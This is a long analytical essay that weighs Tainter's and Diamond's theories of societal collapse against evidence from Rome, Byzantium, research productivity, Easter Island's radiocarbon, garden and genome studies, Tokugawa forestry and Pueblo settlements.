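Newer tests have lowered some of the early figures for silver content, because the surface of an old coin can contain more silver than its core, but the overall decline is not in doubt. Reducing the silver also helped emperors hide what they could afford to pay. Domitian (81–96) paid a legionary 300 denarii a year at 90.8 per cent silver, and Septimius Severus paid 400 at 58.3 per cent. If the coins weighed the same, Severus's soldiers received about 14 per cent less silver than Domitian's, although their nominal pay was a third higher.

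Prices eventually rose to reflect the debasement. A modius of wheat, about nine litres, normally cost half a denarius in the second century. In 301 the government fixed the price at 100 denarii, and by 338 the same amount cost more than 10,000 in Egypt. Tainter describes debasement as taxing the future to pay for the present.

### Diocletian, Constantine and the deserted fields

Between 235 and 284 the Roman Empire had at least 27 recognised emperors, and it nearly broke apart. Diocletian (284–305) and Constantine (306–337) held it together by making the state much larger. Diocletian divided the government among four rulers, each with a court and staff, and split the provinces into smaller ones. The army grew from just over 300,000 before 235 to about 650,000 by the end of the fourth century. Because money had lost its value, the government collected taxes in goods, and it conscripted labour.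 It made sons of soldiers and civil servants follow their fathers' occupations and tied tenant farmers to the land.

The army was Rome's main burden, so the word "bureaucracy" is misleading. The civil service was a small part of the cost. It had just over 30,000 members by the fifth century, fewer than one for every 20 soldiers, and Tainter estimates that the new administration cost as much as two or three extra legions. The population had also shrunk. If an army doubles while the population falls by a fifth, each taxpayer must support two and a half times as many soldiers.

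The tax system made matters worse because the government demanded the land tax whether or not anyone farmed the land, and could charge the tax on abandoned fields to neighbouring owners or the whole village. If ten farmers each owe 100 and two of them leave, the other eight owe 125 each, which gives them a reason to leave too. In 422, more than a third of the imperial estates in the province around Carthage were deserted, as were more than half of those in the neighbouring province.

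People at the time blamed taxation for the deserted land, and Tainter finds the three alternatives he considers insufficient. Exhausted soil does not explain why desertion was just as severe in Egypt, where the Nile renewed the fields every year. A shortage of workers does not explain why some landowners abandoned estates that still had tenants and slaves. Barbarian raids do not explain the pattern either, since some of the worst-affected provinces were not the ones that suffered most from raiding.

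But the figures come from tax records, and an official might list a field as deserted because nobody would admit to owning it, or because it had never been worth farming. Archaeological surveys have since found busy farms and villages in late Roman North Africa and northern Syria. The historian Peter Heather argues in *The Fall of the Roman Empire* (2005) that the countryside was prospering in most provinces during the fourth century. He blames the fall of the West on invasions set off by the Huns and on the tax revenue Rome lost with its provinces. In his account, the state was still rich when the invasions began, but they were too large for it to withstand.

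Tainter also makes a questionable comparison. He writes that the new army and administration brought no increase in benefits because they only preserved what the empire already had. But a flood wall benefits a town by keeping out floods, even though the town looks the same as before. He should have compared the enlarged state with an empire that had not enlarged its army, which might have fallen in the third century. The enlarged state gave the West almost two more centuries. Tainter can still argue that the expense left the West weaker at the end, but the return on Diocletian's reforms cannot be judged by whether conditions improved.

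### Why the East lasted, and how it became simpler

The Eastern Roman Empire had the same laws, coinage and reformed administration as the West but lasted almost a thousand years longer. Tainter cites an estimate that the West's budget was a third of the East's, although its northern frontier was more than twice as long. The East therefore had more than six times as much revenue for each mile of its own northern frontier. It also had a border with Persia, but wars there were infrequent.

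Tainter concludes that the East's wealth gave it a higher marginal return on complexity. If the two states were equally complex and only the poorer, more exposed one fell, the comparison also supports the simpler explanation that money and geography made the difference.

The Eastern empire, which historians usually call Byzantine by this period, faced its own crisis in the seventh century. The emperor Heraclius, who was fighting Persia, halved official pay around 615. Between 634 and 642 Arab armies took Syria, Palestine and Egypt, and with them much of the empire's revenue. It could no longer pay for its army. Commanders withdrew into Anatolia, in modern Turkey, where the troops settled in military districts that became known as themes. Generals gradually took over the work of civil governors. Soldiers came to support themselves from farms and received much less cash, so the government needed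 less tax to pay them.

Historians of Byzantium disagree about how deliberate this was. Warren Treadgold thinks the emperor Constans II gave soldiers land around 660. John Haldon finds no good evidence for such a grant and thinks the government first supplied its troops with goods, while soldiers acquired land over generations.

Life became simpler for civilians as well. According to Macmillan's *From an Urban to a Rural Way of Life*, a textbook account, towns spent their limited money on thick walls and solid churches instead of marketplaces and baths, and more trade took place by barter. The empire had many free peasants who worked their own land, and Constantinople still made fine silk. But the crisis was hard on the frontier. *Not the End of the World?*, which draws on archaeological surveys and pollen, reports a major fall in population in central and south-western Anatolia between about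 650 and 900.

Tainter gives three possible outcomes when solutions keep costing more: collapse, recovery through simplification, or continued growth that depends on new supplies of energy. He uses Byzantium as his example of simplification. Such cases are rare, partly because "any simplification discomfits elites", according to a summary of his theory quoted by Econlib (2010).

Byzantium is a less clear case than that list suggests. It lost its richest provinces and much of its town life within a few decades, which nearly fits Tainter's definition of collapse. The main difference is that a central government survived to organise what was left. The mountains of southern Anatolia, the walls of Constantinople, and a civil war that divided the Arabs from 656 to 661 all helped it survive. Simplification made the army affordable, but it is impossible to say whether simplification would have saved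 the empire without that help. Byzantium later recovered, and by 1025 it was again the strongest state in the eastern Mediterranean. If Tainter is right that societies rarely give up complexity, they may do so only after an enemy takes away the means of paying for it.

### Is research becoming less productive?

Ancient states left too few records to measure returns directly, so the best modern test is scientific research, where people have counted both effort and results. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues measured research productivity by dividing the growth that research produces by the number of researchers. Keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip, took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They found similar declines in research productivity for crop yields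 and medicine. For the whole American economy, as *Below the Surface* (2026) also reports, research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s, or about 5 per cent a year. At that rate, a country has to double its research effort about every 14 years to keep growing at the same speed.

This fits Tainter's idea that people find the easy answers first. But Bloom and colleagues measured growth in percentages. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip adds far more transistors today than it did in 1971, so a constant growth rate requires ever larger absolute gains. Part of the fall therefore comes from trying to sustain exponential growth, a harder task than Tainter's ancient societies attempted.

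Tainter tested the idea with Deborah Strumsky and José Lobo in *Complexity and the Productivity of Innovation* (2010). In American patents from 1974 to 2005, they found that teams of inventors had grown and patents per inventor had fallen by about a fifth. *The Innovation Paradox* (2023) cites a later study that also found fewer patents per inventor. Patent counts are an imperfect measure of innovation because they give a new kind of engine the same weight as a bottle cap.

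Some researchers instead use later patents to measure how far an invention displaces what came before it. An invention counts as disruptive if the patents that cite it ignore the older work it built on, and as an addition to that work if they cite both. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), an inventory of such studies, includes one of 2.9 million American patents from 1977 to 2005, which found that the average patent had become less disruptive. Another study, of 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents, reached a similar result. Critics have since argued that gaps in citation records produce much of the decline, because a paper whose references are missing looks completely disruptive.

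The cause of the decline also matters to Tainter's theory. *Below the Surface* suggests that some fields may have little left to discover, which would be a case of diminishing returns. It also suggests that new ideas may fail to get attention because of how institutions choose which research to support, a problem that better institutions could correct. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) adds that economists disagree about whether the decline is real, and that the available measures of research productivity do not rise and fall together.

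Even if the decline is real, it has not led to collapse. The American economy kept growing for decades while its research productivity fell by a factor of 41, because the country could afford to employ ever more researchers. The share of workers who do research cannot rise forever. If one worker in 200 is a researcher, and the number of researchers grows 4 per cent a year faster than the workforce, every worker will be a researcher in about 130 years. The research record is therefore good evidence for Tainter's claim that returns fall, but not for his claim that falling returns bring collapse.

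### Bigger settlements that produced more per head

Tainter includes the size of a society in his definition of complexity, but archaeologists have found returns that increase with size. In *Settlement Scaling and Increasing Returns in an Ancient Society* (2015), Scott Ortman and colleagues compared settlements of different sizes in the Basin of Mexico before the Spanish conquest. The rate of monument construction and the size of houses both increased faster than population.

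Their theory is that people in larger settlements live closer together and so meet, trade and cooperate more often. It predicts that total output rises roughly as population to the power of 7/6, so a settlement ten times as large as another would produce about 47 per cent more per person. The same pattern appears in modern cities, which suggests that it does not depend on modern markets or governments.

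This counts against Tainter's argument but does not refute it. Comparing large and small settlements does not show what happens when one society adds another layer of officials. A city might also be productive while the empire that rules it spends more and more to guard its borders. Ortman and colleagues count a pyramid as output, whereas Tainter would count it as something rulers build to justify their position and then have to maintain. House size is better evidence that the inhabitants benefited, though averages can hide inequality among them.

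Rising returns to size make it harder to claim that growing complexity must always reach a point where it stops being worthwhile. Tainter writes only that it "often" does.

### A different cause for the same curve

Bardi, Falsini and Perissi (2018) built a simple mathematical model in *Toward a General Theory of Societal Collapse* and concluded that it supported Tainter. In the model, however, a society declines because it uses up its natural resources.

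The simplest version has a stock of resources, R, and an economy, E, which uses them. Each flow is proportional to the stocks it connects. If the resources do not renew themselves, the model is:

- dR/dt = −kRE
- dE/dt = kRE − mE

The term kRE is production, which turns resources into economy, and m is the rate at which the economy wears out. At first production exceeds wear, so the economy grows. As resources run down, each unit of economy extracts less, until production can no longer replace what wears out.

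Production peaks before the economy does. With k = 0.5, m = 0.1, and starting values of R = 1 and E = 0.01, production peaks when the economy reaches 0.34. The economy then grows by another two-fifths, to 0.49, while production falls by almost half. On a graph of production against the size of the economy, the line rises and then falls, much like Tainter's curve.

Bardi and colleagues also made a version with stocks of pollution and of "bureaucracy", which includes the army, the nobility and the priests. In this version, the decline is usually faster than the growth. Cutting the cost of the bureaucracy does not bring back the earlier prosperity, because the resources have gone. But the bureaucracy in this model makes production more efficient. Returns fall because the mines or soils are running out, and complexity is at most a secondary cause.

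Finding the same curve in both theories therefore does little to confirm Tainter's. Bardi and colleagues are surprised that Tainter never mentions the depletion of Rome's gold and silver mines in Spain in his 1988 book. Miners had to dig deeper as the easy ore ran out, and mining and industry collapsed together in the third century. Emperors may have put less silver in the coins partly because there was less silver. Bardi and colleagues accept that the collapse does not prove the mines were exhausted, since war and plague would also have stopped the work.

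Tainter's theory allows for depletion, since he expects people to mine the richest ore first and to pay more for each ton afterwards. But while a state can dismiss some of its officials if they cost too much, once its mines are empty it has to find others or manage with less silver.

### Can anyone measure complexity?

Tainter wrote in 1988 that a quantitative test of his theory was impossible, because none of the ancient societies that collapsed had kept detailed enough records. *A dynamic network model of societal complexity and resilience* (2021), which builds on his theory, also notes that evidence on how complexity changes over time is scarce. Without an independent measure, the argument can become circular. A historian may conclude from Rome's fall that its complexity had stopped being worthwhile, and then cite the fall as evidence for that conclusion.

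Modellers face the same difficulty. In their 2018 preprint, Bardi and colleagues measured complexity by the size of the bureaucracy. In the abstract of the published version, *Toward a General Theory of Societal Collapse* (2019), complexity is proportional to the size of the economy. They say both versions support Tainter, but a state can have a large economy and few officials, or the reverse.

Researchers have made progress on measuring complexity itself. In 2018 Peter Turchin and colleagues used the Seshat databank, one of Kemp's sources, to score 414 societies on features such as population, levels of administration, writing and money. The scores tended to rise together, and a single scale captured about three-quarters of the variation. Researchers could use such a scale to tell whether a society was becoming more or less complex without knowing whether it later collapsed.

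Measuring the benefits is harder. For American medicine, Tainter divided life expectancy by the share of national income spent on health, and found that this index fell between 1930 and 1982. But the index can fall even when people live longer. If life expectancy rises from 60 to 75 years while health spending rises from 4 to 10 per cent of income, the index halves, from 15 to 7.5. Whether that is a poor return depends on what else the money could have bought and how much people value the extra years.

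Another weakness is Tainter's claim that collapse becomes mathematically likely, given enough time, once returns fall. The same is true of any state that faces random shocks, because it will eventually meet one it cannot survive. A state with a 0.5 per cent risk of falling each year has a 63 per cent chance of falling within 200 years, and one with a 2 per cent risk has a 98 per cent chance. To test the theory, researchers would have to check whether the yearly risk rises as returns fall. According to Resilience's *The Tainterian dynamic and the advent of the 'Great Simplification'* (2026), the anthropologist Edmund Leach was among the early critics of a theory that seemed so simple and applied so widely.

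### Too little, too late: the foxes of Tasmania

A solution can also fail because it comes too late. Diamond's example is Tasmania, which had no foxes, although they had overrun mainland Australia and helped wipe out many of its small native mammals. In the text of his 2003 lecture on the website Edge, he says that someone had illegally released 32 foxes in Tasmania two or three years earlier. Environmentalists learned of this around March 2002 and begged the government to kill the foxes before the breeding season began in about July. The government debated until June and then committed a million dollars. Diamond feared that it would soon face 128 foxes instead of 32, assuming 16 pairs with six cubs each. He had not heard how the effort turned out.

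The government then spent tens of millions of dollars over more than a decade, but its hunters never caught a live fox. The evidence for foxes was mainly animal droppings that tested positive for fox DNA and a few carcasses. In 2013, Stephen Sarre and colleagues concluded from the droppings that foxes were widespread in Tasmania. Clive Marks and other critics replied that the tests could give false positives and people could have brought carcasses and other evidence to the island.

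Peter Caley and colleagues approached the question differently in 2015. Where foxes are common, hunters shoot them and drivers run them over. The last known kill by a hunter was in 2001, and the last fox found dead on a road was in 2006. They calculated that by 2013 the foxes had most likely died out, or that only a small, weak population remained.

Foxes may therefore never have become established, in which case Diamond's example describes a threat that did not develop. A few may have arrived and died out on their own, or the programme may have killed the last of them and so succeeded despite its late start. The government could not easily tell which had happened, because each possibility would leave an island without foxes. Stopping early might have let a few survivors breed, so the government kept paying to search for animals that might not have been there.

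## Did the famous collapses happen this way?

Diamond's best-known example of a society that destroyed itself is Easter Island, which its people call Rapa Nui. It covers about 164 square kilometres, and the nearest inhabited island is more than 1,900 kilometres away. Its isolation makes it a useful test because outsiders probably had little to do with its troubles before a Dutch expedition arrived in 1722. Much of the evidence that archaeologists and geneticists have gathered since Diamond wrote contradicts him.

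### Diamond's account of Easter Island

In his 2003 lecture, Diamond said that the Easter Islanders cut down their forest for canoes and firewood, and to move and raise their stone statues. Once the trees had gone, they could not build canoes and nothing protected the topsoil. People turned to cannibalism, he said, and 90 per cent died.

The anthropologist Clifford Geertz summarised Diamond's longer version of the Easter Island story in his March 2005 review of *Collapse* for The New York Review of Books. Diamond dated the society from about 900 to 1700 and gave estimates of its peak population from 6,000 to 30,000. In his account, rival chiefs put up ever larger statues, and when the crisis came, people turned against their leaders and pulled the statues down. Diamond compared this to Romanians toppling statues of Ceaușescu.

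Diamond also answered his students' question about the last palm by suggesting that nobody may have noticed it fall, because the big trees had gone long before and only saplings were left. His account therefore combines creeping normalcy with competition between chiefs and attachment to the statues.

This theory depends on a large population having crashed before 1722. European visitors in the 1700s estimated that between 1,500 and 3,000 people lived on the island. If the population had once been 15,000, a common figure in versions of the theory, only 10 to 20 per cent of that number remained.

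### Counting people with radiocarbon dates

Nobody counted the islanders before 1722, so archaeologists estimate their numbers from indirect evidence. More people leave behind more charcoal and bone, so the number of radiocarbon dates from a period is a rough guide to its population. Each date is a range of possible years, and researchers add the ranges together to make a curve. But the amount of radioactive carbon in the atmosphere has varied, which can create false peaks in the curve.

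In *Ecology of the collapse of Rapa Nui society* (2020), Mauricio Lima and colleagues applied this method to 244 dates from 95 sites. They identified population declines in 1430–1550 and 1640–1700, and argued that deforestation and a drier climate caused them.

DiNapoli, Crema and colleagues (2021), in *Approximate Bayesian Computation of radiocarbon and paleoenvironmental record shows population resilience*, concluded that these declines came from the method. The first decline coincides with a steep part of the curve that converts radiocarbon measurements into calendar years, where false peaks are likely. Lima and colleagues had also counted one settlement, Anakena, as about 15 sites, and included about 70 dates from ceremonial places that may be weak evidence of population size.

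For their own analysis, DiNapoli and colleagues used 201 dates from 47 places where people had lived or produced food. They assumed that the population, N, grew from one year to the next like this:

N(t) = N(t−1) × exp(r[1 − N(t−1)/K(t−1)])

r is the growth rate and K is the number of people the island could support. K stayed constant in one version of the model. In the other three, it could change with the amount of palm pollen in lake mud, with a climate index that tends to be higher in dry periods, or with both. For each version they tried 250,000 combinations of settings, generated an artificial set of dates from each, and kept the 1,000 combinations whose dates came closest to the real ones. In all four versions the population grew steadily until 1722.

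DiNapoli and colleagues say that this disproves a decline before European contact, which is more than the method can establish. If K, the number of people the island could support, is constant and the population starts below it, this equation produces growth that levels off. A decline is possible only if fewer palms or a drier climate reduce K, so none of the four versions could show a crash that began with a war between clans. The estimated effect of climate is also very uncertain. A rise of one unit in the index could have cut K by 24 per cent or raised it by 49 per cent. DiNapoli and colleagues acknowledge that they have too few dates to tell the four versions apart. Their analysis does establish that a collapse isn't needed to explain the dates.

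Evidence from the monuments also contradicts Diamond's chronology. DiNapoli told Scientific American that islanders kept building and using the statues' stone platforms until Europeans arrived.

### How many people could the gardens feed?

The islanders grew sweet potatoes in rock gardens, spreading or burying broken stone to keep the soil moist, shelter the plants from wind and slowly release minerals. If archaeologists knew the area of these gardens, they could estimate how many people the gardens fed.

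In *Island-wide characterization of agricultural production challenges the demographic collapse hypothesis* (2024), Davis, DiNapoli and colleagues trained a computer model to recognise rock gardens in satellite images taken in shortwave infrared light, which responds to soil moisture and minerals. The model classified about 82 per cent of its test samples correctly. After removing obvious mistakes by hand, the researchers estimated that gardens covered 0.76 square kilometres, less than half a per cent of the island. A 2013 survey, whose classifications were only about 60 per cent accurate, had estimated between 4.9 and 21.1 square kilometres.

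Davis and colleagues then calculated that the gardens could feed at most 3,901 people, far below an earlier upper estimate of about 17,500. But they appear to have made an arithmetic error, because their table of food production uses 760 hectares, while the gardens' 0.76 square kilometres is 76 hectares. At their highest yield, 5.09 tons per hectare a year, 76 hectares would produce about 387 tons. A ton a year feeds roughly one person, so the gardens would have fed about 390 people. Columbia Climate School's *Study Challenges Popular Idea That Easter Islanders Committed 'Ecocide'* gives the area as 188 acres, which is also 76 hectares.

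If the smaller area is right, the islanders must have got most of their food from other sources, since even the lowest European estimate was 1,500 people. The gardens are then a poor guide to the maximum population. If the area was really 760 hectares (7.6 square kilometres), the result falls within the range of the 2013 survey, so it does not overturn it.

*A new study challenges the idea that Rapa Nui islanders caused an 'ecocide'* (Bower, 2024) reports different criticisms of the survey from other archaeologists. Christopher Stevenson, who worked on the earlier estimates, says it missed gardens on the slopes of the island's largest volcano. Sarah Sherwood and Jo Anne Van Tilburg have found signs of farming in fertile soil that needed no rocks. They also say the survey cannot rule out that the gardens failed to feed a fast-growing population. For now, the gardens are weak evidence for either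 side.

### Fifteen genomes

Genetic evidence is a better test of whether the population crashed. *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas* (Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues, 2024) reports the genomes of 15 islanders whose remains are in a Paris museum. Radiocarbon dates place them broadly between 1670 and 1950, but collectors had taken the remains of 11 by 1877 and the rest by 1935. The islanders probably lived before the 1860s, so their DNA should carry traces of any disaster in the 1600s.

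Moreno-Mayar and colleagues found that the breeding population was smallest about 28 generations before these people were born, around the time of settlement, and then grew steadily. They estimated its size from how often genetic variants at different places on a chromosome occur together. In a small population, people share many ancestors, so variants tend to occur together. Each generation reshuffles the chromosomes and weakens these links, so the strength of the links between variants at different distances from each other indicates how large the population was at different times.

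A single curve can fit more than one history, so the researchers also simulated populations that went through a second crash in the 1600s, varying its severity, and compared the simulated genomes with the real ones. The real genomes did not fit any history in which only 10 to 50 per cent of people survived.

This is strong evidence against a loss of 90 per cent, but the test could not exclude a smaller loss, such as a third of the population, which would still have been a catastrophe. The method also measures changes in the size of the breeding population and cannot give the total number of people.

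The genome evidence carries extra weight because it came from a separate group of researchers. Terry Hunt and Carl Lipo, archaeologists who have long argued against a collapse, co-wrote both the radiocarbon study and the garden survey.

The same genomes contain about 10 per cent Native American ancestry, which entered the population between about 1250 and 1430. Someone therefore crossed the ocean between Polynesia and South America, so the islanders or their ancestors were less isolated than Diamond supposed.

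### Who or what destroyed the forest?

Nobody disputes that Rapa Nui's forest disappeared. Archaeology's *Invasive Rats May Have Contributed to Deforestation of Rapa Nui* (2025) estimates that the island had 15 million palms before the Polynesians arrived around 1200. The Dutch saw only a few isolated trees when they arrived.

Hunt and Lipo blame much of the loss on Polynesian rats, which arrived with the settlers and ate palm nuts. In *Reassessing the role of Polynesian rats (Rattus exulans) in Rapa Nui* (2025), they calculate that the rats could have multiplied to 11.2 million within 47 years and eaten 95 per cent of the seeds, enough to stop the palms from replacing themselves. They also attribute some of the loss to people clearing forest at the same time. In a Binghamton University article, Lipo describes the rats as an unintended consequence of settlement.

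The figure of 11.2 million comes from a model and works out to nearly 700 rats per hectare. Diamond had rejected an earlier version of this argument in 2011, pointing to evidence that people had cut and burned the palms. Andreas Mieth and Hans-Rudolf Bork reported in 2010 that fewer than a tenth of the old nutshells they examined had tooth marks.

Whether axes or rats destroyed the forest affects which of Diamond's failures applies. Islanders who felled trees knew they had fewer left. If rats ate the seeds, the old palms could have stood for generations while hardly any young ones grew beneath them, and the forest would have looked healthy until the old trees died. This would be an understandable failure to perceive the threat.

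Drought may also have played a part. The sediment record from the lake in Rano Raraku's crater has gaps between the fifteenth and eighteenth centuries, which some researchers attribute to the lake drying out. The ecologist Valentí Rull argues that drought disrupted the society and ended monument building. DiNapoli and colleagues reply that most of their dates come from coastal settlements, which do not show a decline, and that islanders could drink groundwater that emerged along the shore. SocPortal's *Scientists refute the myth of "ecocide" on Easter Island* (2025) reports on a newer sediment study that points to drought, rather than the islanders, as the cause. Even evidence of a severe drought would not show that many people died.

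### The collapse that people recorded

The island's population did collapse, but after the Europeans came. In the 1860s, slave raiders from Peru kidnapped about a third of the islanders. Only a few returned, and a smallpox epidemic followed. According to Moreno-Mayar and colleagues, the population fell to an estimated 110. If 3,000 people lived there before the raids, the population fell by about 96 per cent, more than Diamond attributed to deforestation.

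The evidence for a war before 1722 is also weaker than it once seemed. Archaeologists used to interpret the island's many obsidian blades as spear points, but in 2016 Lipo and colleagues analysed the shapes of more than 400 and concluded that they varied too much to be specialised weapons and were probably general-purpose tools. The Dutch found statues still standing in 1722, and visitors first described fallen ones later in the century. Islanders may therefore have toppled many of the statues after contact, when new diseases and violence could have turned them against their leaders.

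Parts of Diamond's account still hold. People and the rats they brought destroyed a forest and drove its palm to extinction. Without large trees, the islanders stopped making long voyages and lost access to deep-water fish. They responded by farming the cleared land and improving it with stones, and DiNapoli and colleagues argue that clearing the forest helped the population grow. If so, losing the trees harmed the islanders, but they coped.

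Diamond defended his account against Hunt and Lipo, as did Paul Bahn and John Flenley, whose earlier book presented the island as a warning to the rest of the world. Lima and colleagues made a statistical case for a collapse. The idea of a collapse also remains common in ecology and economics, where researchers have built models in which the island's population rises and then falls. Such models can show how a collapse might have happened, but they are not evidence that one did. Roman (2023), in *Theories and Models*, notes that the economists who developed them added variables over time but did not try to fit the models better to the archaeology.

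### The wider criticism of Diamond

Archaeologists and historians have made similar objections to Diamond's other cases. *Questioning Collapse* (2009), edited by Patricia McAnany and Norman Yoffee, grew out of a 2006 meeting of the American Anthropological Association. Its fifteen contributors cover many of the places in Diamond's books, including Rapa Nui, Greenland, Mesopotamia and the Maya lowlands. They argue that societies under pressure more often changed, moved or reorganised than disappeared. The book profiles living descendants, such as Maya and Pueblo people, to show that a people can survive the ruin of its cities.

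Diamond reviewed the book in *Nature* in February 2010 and objected that it makes no sense to call a society resilient if everyone in it died, or if it lost most of its people along with its writing and government. This objection is fair for the Norse Greenlanders, whose settlements ended completely, but it works less well for Rapa Nui, where the main question is whether most of the people died before 1722. Diamond did not tell readers that the book was largely a criticism of his own work. The contributors and their publisher complained about a conflict of interest, and *Nature* printed a response from McAnany and Yoffee in April.

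Geertz had made a different criticism in 2005. He called Diamond's cases "opportunistically chosen" and his view of human behaviour sociologically thin. He argued that Diamond treats a society as if it were a person who perceives, decides and acts. The American dispute over light burning is a good example of what this leaves out.

In *Archaeology of Overshoot and Collapse* (2006), Tainter examined whether archaeologists had found any society that collapsed because of overshoot, the growth of population or consumption beyond what resources can sustain. He concluded that the literature contained no confirmed case of a society collapsing because overpopulation or mass consumption had degraded its environment. Such a case is hard to confirm because it requires evidence of growth, damage and collapse, and evidence that each led to the next. Tainter also has a stake in the result, since his own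 theory gives resources a smaller role. But later research on Rapa Nui, the case that seemed to fit best, has mostly supported him.

Tainter reviewed *Questioning Collapse* in 2010 and praised the attempt, but thought that some contributors had kept too much of Diamond's framework. A writer who argues that a society succeeded rather than failed still assumes that societies make choices and should be judged on them.

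### Choosing cases by how they ended

Diamond began with societies that had ended badly and looked for the mistakes that had led there. This can make a common habit look like a cause of collapse. Imagine 100 societies, of which 20 collapsed:

| | Collapsed | Survived |
|---|---|---|
| Rulers ignored a warning | 16 | 64 |
| Rulers acted on a warning | 4 | 16 |

Ignoring warnings does not explain why some societies collapsed, because the rulers of surviving societies ignored warnings just as often. A historian who studies only the collapses finds that rulers ignored warnings in four cases out of five, and can mistake this for the cause.

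Roman also points out that most societies went through droughts, invasions and elite quarrels many times before the one that supposedly destroyed them. Anyone who blames the last drought has to explain why the society survived the earlier ones.

Knowing the outcome, or thinking they know it, also affects how historians judge motives. Those who believe the island collapsed can easily see its statues as a reckless waste of timber and labour, while those who believe it coped may see them as a sensible way for clans to mark their land and water or to compete without fighting. The islanders left no written explanation that would settle the matter.

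Diamond was aware of the problem and had already done a better-designed study. In 2004 he and the archaeologist Barry Rolett published a comparison of 69 Pacific islands in *Nature*. They used early European descriptions to judge how much forest each island had lost, then compared the losses with nine environmental features, such as rainfall, island size and soil age. Dry, cool, remote islands with old soils tended to lose more forest. Easter Island had one of the most fragile environments in the sample, and Rolett and Diamond concluded that its people had not been unusually careless. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the subtitle of Diamond's book, "How Societies Choose to Fail or Succeed".

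### Did Japan choose to save its forests?

Diamond's successful forest managers, such as Tonga, the Inca Empire and Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns (1603–1868), support his argument only if rulers' decisions, rather than a more favourable environment, explain their success. Volcanic ash had given Tonga fertile soils. Mud from a lake near Cuzco contains more alder pollen from around 1100 onwards, so people in that part of the Andes may have been growing trees for centuries before the Inca built their empire. Japan has by far the best written records of the three.

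Diamond relies mainly on the historian Conrad Totman, whose book *The Green Archipelago* (1989) traces how Japan's forests declined and recovered. After a long period of civil war, the shoguns and regional lords built castles, temples and cities, mostly of wood. In 1657 a fire destroyed more than half of Edo, now Tokyo, and rebuilding it took huge amounts of timber. By the late 1600s loggers had stripped most of the accessible old forest on the main islands.

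In 1666 the shogun's government warned that the loss of trees was causing erosion and floods, and told people to plant seedlings. Over the following decades, officials surveyed woodland, closed some forests, posted guards and limited how much timber people of each rank could use. According to a saying in the Kiso valley, which was famous for its cypress, the penalty for cutting down a tree was beheading.

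These rules slowed the losses, but large-scale planting spread only from the late 1700s, about a century after the warning. By then landowners and villagers had worked out contracts to share the proceeds of a plantation. Without these contracts, few people could afford to plant trees that might take 50 years or more to reach a useful size. Many lords also expected their heirs to rule the same land, so unlike the logging companies in Diamond's example, they had a reason to care about its future income.

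Japan's rulers acted only after timber had become scarce, floods had become common and the damage was severe, so the Japanese foresaw the problem no better than other people. They succeeded partly because the damage was reversible. As Diamond himself points out, trees grow back quickly in Japan because it has heavy rain and young soils enriched by volcanic ash, and it had few sheep or goats to eat the seedlings. On Rapa Nui, officials with the same rules and guards would have had to protect a palm that grew slowly in poor, dry soil, while rats ate its seeds.

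Japan also moved some of the pressure elsewhere. Its farmers bought fish fertiliser from Hokkaido, where merchants exploited the labour and fishing grounds of the indigenous Ainu. Population growth slowed sharply after the early 1700s, which limited demand for wood, but famines in the 1780s and 1830s killed hundreds of thousands of people. It is reasonable to say that Japan succeeded in keeping its forests, but it less clearly succeeded in protecting its people from hunger.

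### Warning signs before Pueblo societies changed

Researchers can avoid some of the problems of hand-picked cases by studying many societies, or one region over many centuries, with the same method. Marten Scheffer, Timothy Kohler and colleagues did this for the Pueblo peoples of the American Southwest in *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies* (2021). They used tree-ring dates from old beams to reconstruct how much people built each year over several centuries. Building dropped sharply several times as people abandoned settlements and ways of life.

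Scheffer and colleagues looked for "critical slowing down", which means that a system takes longer and longer to recover from small shocks as it becomes less stable. A simple model illustrates the idea. Let x be the distance of building activity from its normal level:

x(t+1) = φ·x(t) + shock

If φ is 0.5, only 3 per cent of a shock remains after five years. If φ is 0.9, 59 per cent remains, and the ups and downs have about four times the variance. A rising φ is therefore a warning sign even if the average level of building has not changed.

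They found such signals before repeated transformations of Pueblo societies. Archaeological evidence of growing violence, and in some periods of growing inequality, fits this pattern. The researchers concluded that slow changes inside these societies had left them vulnerable to droughts they might have survived earlier.

The last of these upheavals, in the late 1200s, was violent in places. *Consequences of climate-driven relocation in the Prehispanic US Southwest* reports that attackers killed at least 40 residents of one village, Castle Rock Pueblo. The inhabitants of Cowboy Wash left without most of their belongings. Their descendants live in the Pueblo communities of Arizona and New Mexico today, so both Diamond and his critics could cite the case as support.

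This is some of the best evidence that a society can weaken for decades before a crisis. However, Scheffer and colleagues examined periods that they already knew led up to upheavals, so the results cannot show how often the same signal appears and nothing happens. The Pueblo people also could not have used the signal. For example, if φ rose from 0.5 to 0.7 between one 60-year period and the next, the difference would be only about 1.4 times its standard error, even for someone with a complete record and modern statistics, because the uncertainty in each estimate of φ is about √((1−φ²)/n).

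### Do states become more fragile with age?

In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), Scheffer, Kemp and colleagues applied survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study the risk of death, to hundreds of premodern states. They found that a state's risk of ending rose steeply for about its first two centuries and then levelled off.

Tainter's theory predicts a rising risk, so the result partly supports it. But if complexity kept growing and its returns kept falling, the risk should keep rising after two centuries. Scheffer and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including environmental damage, growing complexity and inequality, but their data cannot separate them. As in Kemp's figures, the end of a state may mean only a change of rulers.

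Missing records could explain part of the apparent rise in risk. If every state had a constant 0.5 per cent risk of ending each year, about 22 per cent would end within their first 50 years. If historians had lost track of half of those, only about 12 per cent of recorded states would have ended that early, and the risk would seem to rise sharply after 50 years even though it never changed. Missing records could explain an increase that lasts two centuries only if many older states were missing too, which is less likely.

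### Recovering from many downturns

In *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* (2024), Philip Riris and colleagues used tens of thousands of radiocarbon dates from 16 regions, covering 30,000 years, to identify more than 150 population downturns. They measured how far each population fell and how well it recovered. Populations that had been through more frequent downturns resisted later ones better and recovered from them more quickly. Farmers and herders suffered downturns more often than other groups, but they also became better at recovering.

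Riris and colleagues suggest that people learned from hardship, for example by storing food or building up ties with neighbours. If so, a slow-moving threat is especially dangerous when it does not cause small crises along the way, because people get no practice dealing with it. But a population has to survive one downturn to have another, so groups with a long history of downturns may have been more resilient from the start, rather than made so by hardship. The study also has the weaknesses of using radiocarbon dates to measure population.

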